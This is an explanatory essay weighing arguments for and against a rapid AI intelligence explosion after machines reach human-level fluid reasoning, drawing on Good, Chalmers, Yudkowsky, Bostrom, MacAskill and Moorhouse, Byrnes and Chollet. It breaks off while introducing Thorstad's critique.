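# Would human-level fluid reasoning in AI lead to a rapid intelligence explosion?

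## What the claim says and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years' worth of progress takes only months. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. It has since become a practical question because AI systems now write code for their successors and run some of the experiments used to develop them. According to one version of the claim, machines will be able to do AI research once they have a single mental ability, reasoning about unfamiliar problems as well as people do, and an explosion will follow.

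### Fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge

Psychologists call that ability fluid reasoning, or fluid intelligence. It means solving a problem on the spot without a learned method, as a traveller does when she works out an unfamiliar ticket machine in a language she cannot read. Crystallized knowledge is the stock of facts and practised skills a person already has. Someone who answers "fifty-six" to seven times eight is drawing on that stock and hardly reasoning.

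The psychologist Raymond Cattell put the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" ability into print in 1943. In a passage reprinted in *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016), he describes fluid ability as a general capacity to see relations between things, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits that fluid ability first built and that no longer need it. Letters from the time indicate that Cattell had adopted and renamed an idea of Donald Hebb's. Hebb had tested patients after brain surgery, and one of them scored well above average on language tests but below average on the others. If Hebb had given only the language tests, the man's intelligence would have looked unimpaired.

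Cattell's former student John Horn, who developed the theory further, used a puzzle to show how the two abilities can reach the same answer. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra writes x for the number of one-legged patients, adds two shoes for each of the (100 − x)/2 two-legged patients who wear shoes, and gets x + (100 − x) = 100. A child who hasn't learned algebra might notice that if half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, they average one each, the same as the one-legged patients, so the answer must be 100.

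An examiner cannot tell from the answer alone whether the solver reasoned it out or recalled it. This is a much bigger problem with AI systems than with people, because AI systems have trained on a large share of everything ever written, and a question that looks new to the examiner may have appeared in their training data.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person needs some general ability to learn to play chess well, but a chess program can play well without it. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, over some range of tasks, after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and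 how far the tasks depart from that practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither could have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

This definition is somewhat wider than fluid reasoning because it also includes memory and strategies for learning. Chollet did not offer it as the "one true" definition. He presented it with a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), meant to measure fluid intelligence in machines and people on equal terms.

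The main alternative is a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency, and scores it on ten abilities worth 10% each. On-the-spot reasoning, general knowledge and long-term memory storage are three of the ten. A system with perfect reasoning and nothing else would score 10%. Knowledge raises the score on this list, whereas Chollet's definition corrects for it. The abilities can also develop unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 7 of the 10 points for reasoning and none for long-term memory storage.

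*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Chollet's definition relies so heavily on one class of abstract puzzle that it may measure only aptitude for that class. This matters a lot for the explosion claim, because a system could do well on visual puzzles without being good at AI research.

### How AI gets better today

Developers build a large AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the second stage is where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

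Better models come from four inputs:

- research labour, meaning the people, and increasingly the AI systems, who think up changes, write the code and interpret the results;
- experiments, which are trial runs on computer chips to find out whether an idea works;
- training compute, the computing power that goes into training the model itself;
- data, which includes text for pretraining and also the problems and feedback for reinforcement learning.

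*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also counts inference compute, the computing power that AI systems use while they run. For a company whose AI does research, spending on inference compute is in effect the wage bill for machine labour.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released product. Companies mostly don't publish such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers allocate computing power and how much AI research AI itself performs.

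Labour and experiments together produce gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, tries to separate these gains from the effect of using more chips. It estimates that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole process, and use threefold in their own calculation.

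Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI does some of the research that improves AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it. In that broad sense it has already begun, but we can infer little from that about how fast it will go.

### Three things called an intelligence explosion

In everyday use, "intelligence explosion" means that years of progress happen in months. Research has to become much faster than it was, but it doesn't have to keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster overnight and the pace then never rose again, a decade of progress would still take a year.

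Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and chips, because each improvement in AI helps bring about the next one sooner. This can happen without years of progress being packed into months. The following example builds on a case that Cunningham and colleagues mention, the code that carries out a model's arithmetic on its chips. Suppose AI systems are good at improving this code but at no other part of research, and that the code currently gets half of what the chips could deliver. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who find the next improvement faster. But the code can only become twice as efficient. Ordinary progress, at threefold a year, delivers a doubling in under eight months, so when the acceleration runs out, AI is less than eight months ahead of where it would have been. Cunningham and colleagues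 call such episodes "growth spurts".

In the strictest, mathematical sense, an intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for this case, which Ord calls singular growth. Ord is not sure anyone in the field literally expects it to happen. If a model's curve turns vertical at some date, that is better read as a sign that the model stops describing reality before then.

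Very fast growth need not have this shape. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. At a steady 10% a month, the measure would grow a little over threefold in a year, close to the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent algorithmic progress. If the monthly rate instead kept climbing by ten points, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting level after twelve months, which would take five years at the steady rate. It would still be finite then and at every later date.

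So a proof that infinite growth is impossible would not refute the everyday claim. Evidence that AI progress is producing further AI progress would establish that claim only if it also showed how far the process can go.

### The claim and its five premises

As commonly understood, the claim is that if AI systems reach human-level fluid reasoning, AI progress that would have taken years will happen within months. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that far surpassed every human. The present claim starts from a less capable machine and needs five premises to reach its conclusion.

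1. Human-level fluid reasoning is enough to do AI research. Researchers also rely on knowledge, on memory of what they tried last month, and on a sense of which experiments are worth running, which people in the field call taste. The premise holds if AI systems already have these things, or if good reasoning can make up for their absence.

2. Copies of that reasoning are cheap to make and run at scale. One artificial researcher changes little, and a million might change a great deal. Ord, following earlier economic models, treats the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so that halving the computing power each copy needs doubles the number of copies on the same chips. If a machine reasoned like a person but cost far more per hour than a person does, companies would have little reason to replace anyone with it.

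3. Returns to research do not diminish too fast. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and twice as many researchers working at once get less than twice as much done, since they duplicate one another's work. Some decline is compatible with the claim. What matters is whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

4. No other input holds research back. If a trial run occupies a large cluster of chips for three weeks, a million tireless reasoners still have to wait for the result, and they cannot all have a cluster. Data could be the scarce input instead, or human work on whatever parts of research AI still does badly.

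5. Rounds of improvement are short, and there is far to go before a ceiling. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. It varies enormously with the kind of improvement: seconds for rewriting the software that steers a model through a task, months for a better pretraining method, decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The ceiling could lie in the nature of intelligence, or much lower, in what silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow.

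Premises 1 and 2 concern the supply of research labour, and premises 3 to 5 concern how much progress that labour produces. Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For instance, a very large supply of cheap labour could produce years of progress in months even with steeply diminishing returns, at least for a while. But in the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its separate steps, so if one step is close to zero, the whole loop is weak even when the other steps are strong.

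All five assumptions are technical. Even if they all held, a company or government might decline to let the process run. Ord lists enforced pauses and limits on monthly capability gains among the possible restrictions.

The claim is that if AI reached human-level fluid reasoning, a rapid intelligence explosion would follow. This can be true even if no AI has such reasoning yet. It can also be false even if some AI already does, for example because experiments take too long for progress to be rapid. A low score on a reasoning test is therefore no evidence against the claim, and a high score does not confirm it.

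The claim is also compatible with an explosion that doesn't depend on human-level fluid reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes very good at optimising algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, without a matching gain in broader abilities. Practised skill and a large amount of search might be enough for much of that progress. Such an explosion would provide very little evidence about what human-level fluid reasoning can do.

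## The case for a rapid explosion

### Good's three sentences

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and this would lead to an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

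Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass people, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's idea back to 1959. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He got the date wrong, but he expected the machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

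A machine that is better at design than people can design a better machine than they can, but it is less obvious that it can design one better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine that can outdo anything people could design can also outdo itself. Its successor is a better designer again, and the reasoning repeats. Good left open how big each step is and how long it takes. The improvements could get smaller and smaller, or each could take a century.

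### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

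In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also allows for defeaters, his term for things such as a disaster or a decision not to continue. This is a much weaker claim than that years of progress would happen in months, though Chalmers thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the last step.

The second premise depends on whether the method used to reach human-level AI is what Chalmers calls "extendible", meaning that its users can easily improve it to get something smarter. Having children is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron into a computer, since a more exact copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

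The third premise needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it. If the thesis holds, every generation is at least 10% more intelligent than the last, and 49 generations bring at least a hundredfold gain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

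Chalmers regards this thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument and diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural threat to it. He defends the thesis by arguing that small differences in people's design ability seem to make a large difference to what they design. In his example, Turing came up with a computer, while an average person would have come up with nothing important. This isn't very strong evidence, because Turing worked when computing was new and much was left to discover, and the example doesn't show whether the next improvement is harder than the last.

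Whether the thesis is true also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a test, each scores twice as high as the one before. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers replies that only scales that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence matter, which is reasonable but leaves much room for disagreement. Algorithmic efficiency is easier to work with because it has natural units.

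The argument needs only a capacity that helps to produce more of itself and correlates with others we care about, so intelligence need not be a single thing. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of such a capacity, and some specific reasoning ability as one that might correlate with it. This complicates the claim about fluid reasoning, because programming skill might drive the explosion and fluid reasoning might improve only as a by-product.

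Chalmers treats speed separately from intelligence. He quotes a 1996 calculation by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this long before infinity, but machines that became faster without becoming more intelligent could still do years of work in months.

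### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment, asking how much extra thinking an AI gets in return for using some of its thinking to improve how it thinks.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, though he doesn't rest his argument on the comparison. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago in December 1942, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

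The growth was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without counting these late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding difference is between improvements a system can use immediately, such as better software, and improvements that have to wait for a new chip factory.

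Yudkowsky describes three possible worlds. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Suppose, for example, that the return on work is only the logarithm of the work. An AI that puts a million units of effort into improving itself gets about 14 back, and reinvesting those 14 raises the return by roughly one part in a million. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, a view Yudkowsky attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, the first AI to cross the threshold rapidly pulls far ahead of everyone else.

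Yudkowsky's evidence for the third world comes partly from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it should have if every gain in thinking ability required exponentially more effort than the last. He adds that humans developed farming, science and computers but could not use these advances to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He reasons that if our civilisation has grown roughly exponentially with fixed brains, machines that can upgrade theirs should grow faster.

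Yudkowsky calls the short form of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is evidence against a sharp rise in the difficulty of improving intelligence between our ape-like ancestors and us, but the evolutionary record ends at human level, so it can't directly show how hard further improvement would be. Natural selection also tries out changes blindly, so the amount of selection it took to improve brains is a poor guide to how much research it takes to improve AI, especially once researchers have used up the easy ideas.

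Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the two sides of the question into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, the effort depends mainly on how many of them there are, but once AI does it, the effort grows with the AI's own ability. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the added effort, and intelligence increases by the same amount each year.

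Nobody can calculate this ratio, because neither effort nor difficulty has an agreed unit. It still helps explain why people expect so much to change when AI reaches human level. Some think copying AI systems will make the effort enormous, while others think the difficulty will fall sharply once somebody finds the right method.

### Copying researchers

It takes decades to raise and train a human researcher, but a company with one AI researcher can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

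In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends continue, the number of automated researchers of a given ability would grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by at most 4%.

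Suppose that human effort starts at 100 units and AI contributes just one:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Total compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 | 21 times |

AI research effort grows at the same rate throughout. It is barely noticeable in the first year, but by the third, AI does almost all the research. Reaching human level can therefore be a turning point for research even if nothing special happens inside the machines at that point.

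Many inventions have helped people improve them without causing an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which Xerox introduced in 1959 and which must have saved its employees some time as they worked on the next model. The effect faded almost immediately because copying documents is a small part of research. On this view, AI is different because it could take over nearly all of the research work.

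In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply the copying argument to a single AI company. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips one such company has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI reaches expert level at AI research.

In round numbers, going from 3,000 people to the equivalent of three million would increase labour a thousandfold, but duplicated work would keep the speed-up well below that. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow earlier economists in raising the size of the workforce to the power of 0.75, which gives a speed-up of about 180. They also cite some evidence that the power is above 0.5, the value at which the speed-up would be about 32. If only labour mattered, a year of research at the old pace would take between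 two and twelve days.

A company that used all its chips to run copies of an artificial researcher would have millions of researchers but no chips left for experiments to test their ideas.

The workforce would also keep growing. Chan and colleagues say that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make it a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A hundredfold increase takes two years at a growth rate of tenfold a year, and a little over four years at the more cautious threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues use.

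Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder version of the argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected hundreds of millions of automated researchers to make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, in a year or less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider technology in general as well as AI. They calculate that a century of technological progress in one decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own development, yet research effort still grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They accept that physical experiments and equipment would hold progress below what this figure implies, but they don't think the slowdown could be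 large enough to rule out a century of progress in a decade.

### What each copy costs

The figure of millions is based on the assumption that an expert-level AI researcher would need about as much computing power as today's systems, but it might need far more. Developers can often get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. The first system to match an expert may therefore do so by using a huge amount of computing power per task. If it needed a thousand times as much as Chan and colleagues assume, the figure would fall to thousands, roughly the number of people already on staff.

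Proponents reply that high running costs would delay an explosion without preventing it, because those costs would fall quickly. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. If costs fell tenfold a year, a thousandfold cost handicap would disappear in three years, or in a little over two if the chip supply also grew 2.5-fold each year.

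This is a fairly good reply, but the price data are for an ability that was ordinary even in 2022. Nobody has comparable data for expert-level research. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins, so falling prices somewhat overstate efficiency gains. And people mostly want the newest model, so much of the saving goes into running better systems instead of more copies of the old one.

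MacAskill and Moorhouse think that last tendency strengthens their case, since one smarter researcher can achieve more than a crowd of ordinary ones. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. But the example also weakens the copying argument. If a crowd can't make up for a lack of talent, a million copies of a competent reasoner might achieve less than the best few hundred people at a leading company.

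Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from AI that matches top researchers. The claim about fluid reasoning starts from AI with fewer of a researcher's abilities, so the argument from copying supports it only if premise 1 also holds.

### A missing ingredient

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that a rapid explosion could happen without a million copies of an AI, or even AI that does AI research. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, lack something brains have that no amount of extra training will supply. In his view, almost all of their power comes from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them no clear way to go far beyond what people already know.

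Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He sees it as a single, fairly uniform learning method that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the human genome, and evolution changed them only a little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with this same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a compact and extremely powerful learning method that nobody has worked out.

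A machine that learned this way would have to build up its understanding from nothing. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get it far past that. He therefore expects the new method to look irrelevant for a long time. Once it produces its first impressive results, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take zero to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most two calendar years. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system.

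Byrnes expects the difficulty in Bostrom's ratio to be low, whereas the copying argument relies on the effort being enormous. He agrees that the new systems could improve themselves, but thinks this would only shorten a period that would be short anyway.

Byrnes's version of the case is the most closely connected to fluid reasoning. He takes general intelligence to be the ability to work out things one doesn't yet know, and he thinks AI still lacks whatever gives brains that ability. On his account, a machine that had it would soon have every other ability too, and human-level fluid reasoning would be less a cause of the explosion than something that arrives in the middle of it.

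The cortex shows that such a learning method is possible, but short instructions can be very hard to discover and get right. The method could therefore be hard to find, and a half-working version could still be far from finished. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money.

Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research tools, in the same category as programming software, looks weaker than it did in 2025. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Byrnes could be wrong about this and still be right that a much better method exists, and language models might then help to find it.

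### Who holds the view, and what they concede

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, wrote the September 2026 paper with others, including several people with senior posts at AI companies. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

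The signatories are more cautious than Good. They write that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion could happen, but Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider it far from certain. Two of them, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had already found a software intelligence explosion plausible in *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought in 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI-driven software progress would accelerate.

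The company scientists can see internal results that outsiders can't, so their concern deserves some weight, but they may also be inclined to expect a lot from technology they are building. Outside observers disagree even about what is happening now. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some see the first stages of Good's loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others think it is more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

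Good took premises 3 to 5 of the claim for granted. These concern returns to research, other scarce inputs, the length of each round, and the room left to improve. Chan and colleagues concede that the evidence for these premises is incomplete.

For the returns to research effort, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that this result depends on limited data and simplified models.

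Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody has established whether they do. Training data may be a smaller problem for AI research than for biology, because an AI system can quickly test whether a change to its own code works, while a biologist may have to wait for a slow and noisy experiment. Chan and colleagues also say there is no empirical data on which hard-to-automate tasks will remain or how much they would slow progress.

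People who expect a rapid explosion worry least about whether AI has room to improve. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training a language model takes very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood.

The time each round takes is harder to dismiss as an obstacle. A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how many researchers there are. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an already trained model, or by finding ways to train with less computation, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

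## The case against any runaway

Some critics think that human-level reasoning in machines would not set off a runaway. Some object on principle, with arguments that would apply to any AI, however good, and could settle the question now. Other objections are empirical and depend on quantities that still have to be measured and could turn out either way, such as how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

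François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence stresses efficiency in learning new skills, argued largely from principle in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He saw belief in an explosion spreading and cited a 2015 survey in which 29% of AI researchers thought one likely or highly likely and another 21% considered it a serious possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky argued only that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an explosion, not that one would happen.

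### Whether intelligence can be general

Chollet holds that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because each animal's intelligence is specialized for being that kind of animal. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because the brain is adapted from birth to having hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. If intelligence is always skill at some particular kind of problem, it makes little sense to expect a machine's general intelligence to keep increasing.

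Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including an enormous number with no pattern in them, and that the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with methods for predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is right for one particular coin and wrong for the rest. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at

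(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than the fixed guess, but it will never detect a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails, which a person will notice. On a fair coin, none of them does better than guessing, as the theorem implies, but they differ a great deal in how many patterns they can pick up.

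Yudkowsky is right about this. Human brains did not evolve to work on the Moon, but people have walked there because human intelligence applies to a much wider range of problems than an octopus's does. An AI might still reason well over a range of problems that doesn't include AI research, but that would be a limit of the particular system, and tests could reveal it.

### What a mind owes to its surroundings

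Chollet argues that even a very good brain achieves only what its surroundings allow. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language later, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few hard problems to think about. He compares improving only an AI's "brain" to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He adds that people with extremely high IQs do not solve problems thought unsolvable or take over the world, as they would if brainpower were decisive.

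The point about IQ is weak because, as Yudkowsky says, all human brains have nearly the same design, size and speed, so we can learn little from the differences between people about a brain 100 times larger or a million times faster. Similarly, nobody could have learned what humans can do from the fact that the smartest chimpanzees never built a rocket.

He answers the rest with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and ended up far better than any human player. Even if a mind needs experience, it may not need much of it or have to get it slowly. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because the program had the exact rules, could play whole games inside a computer and could always determine who had won. A chemist can't learn how a new compound behaves through self-play.

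Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this remaining difficulty. An agent chooses ideas to test from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of testing a productive idea is therefore

β + (1 − β)r

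Suppose 1% of ideas are productive. An agent with β = 0.1 chooses a productive one about 11% of the time, while a perfect chooser (β = 1) always does, so it progresses about nine times as fast. The advantage never exceeds tenfold, the ratio of the two values of β, however rare productive ideas are. Each test takes the same time no matter who chose it. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in digital work.

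The tenfold limit depends entirely on the value assumed for the weaker agent (with β = 0.001 it would be a thousandfold), so the model doesn't establish that the gain from intelligence is small. It also leaves out that a smarter researcher might design quicker tests. But it does distinguish choosing experiments well from getting results quickly, which are easy to confuse. Luuk grants that the limit is weaker for purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital.

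Today's AI systems are also very unlike a child raised in the wild, because their training text gives them a large part of human culture from the start. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) uses "techne" for the ability to solve problems with technology and similar aids, as distinct from an individual's own intelligence. An AI that works inside a company and can use its software, papers and computer clusters has a good deal of techne too. Chollet's argument from the environment is therefore much stronger against an isolated superintelligent AI than against one with these resources. His remaining point is that experiments take time, and how much time they take is an empirical question.

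### Who designs the next machine

Chollet also objects that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own. If superhuman AI arrives, he argues, countless people will have built it over a very long time, with the help of books, mathematics, computers and the internet. He thinks a single such AI will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises the related question of what precisely the "self" is in recursive self-improvement.

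Yudkowsky replies that Chollet's argument requires a general rule that no single system can get much further with a problem than human civilisation has. Chess and Go programs are counterexamples, and Chollet gives no reason why designing AI should be an exception. Yudkowsky also thinks it makes little difference whether we describe machines that work together as one agent or as a hundred.

This is the weakest of Chollet's arguments, and it is weaker still if AI researchers can be copied. A company would run very many copies and give them the tools its human researchers use. The copies would only have to do what a few thousand employees do now, which is to improve on the current model, rather than repeat the work of civilisation. Those employees depend on chips, electricity and data that other people supply. That dependence raises the question of whether supplies would run short, but it gives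 no reason to think that machines can't design better machines.

### Steady progress from growing resources

Chollet's last argument is about science, which he considers possibly the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Discoveries lead to instruments and methods that help with further discoveries, and the resources devoted to science have grown exponentially, but he says progress has been linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and mathematics isn't moving much faster than in 1920. Researchers also need ever longer training and work in ever narrower fields. Mind Matters (2018) summarises his view as being that AI will help human intelligence increase, but at the same linear pace.

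Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, so feedback loops in the real world don't always produce linear growth. That is true, but economic output is not science. He also makes the good point that every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas a machine's knowledge can be copied. He broadly agrees with Chollet about the facts of recent science but blames them on human bureaucracies, whose faults he would not expect in a unified AI. He gives no evidence that bureaucracies are to blame, and it is at least as likely that discoveries simply get harder to make.

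This argument holds, but its conclusion is weaker than Chollet supposes, because steady progress in the past doesn't rule out years' worth of progress in months. If each step of progress takes twice as much research effort as the one before, progress is linear as long as effort grows exponentially, and its speed depends on how fast effort grows. Human research effort doubles about every 18 years at the growth rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give, while AI research effort would double every 11 weeks if the trends they describe continued. A step that used to take 18 years would then take 11 weeks, and progress would still be linear. Shortages of other inputs would slow this down, perhaps by a lot.

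According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet has since argued that simply making models bigger has reached its limits as a route to intelligence, and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. His argument is about how machines might gain fluid reasoning, and it leaves open what would happen once they had it.

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

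In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) asks whether anyone has given good reasons to expect the general intelligence of self-improving AI to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible.

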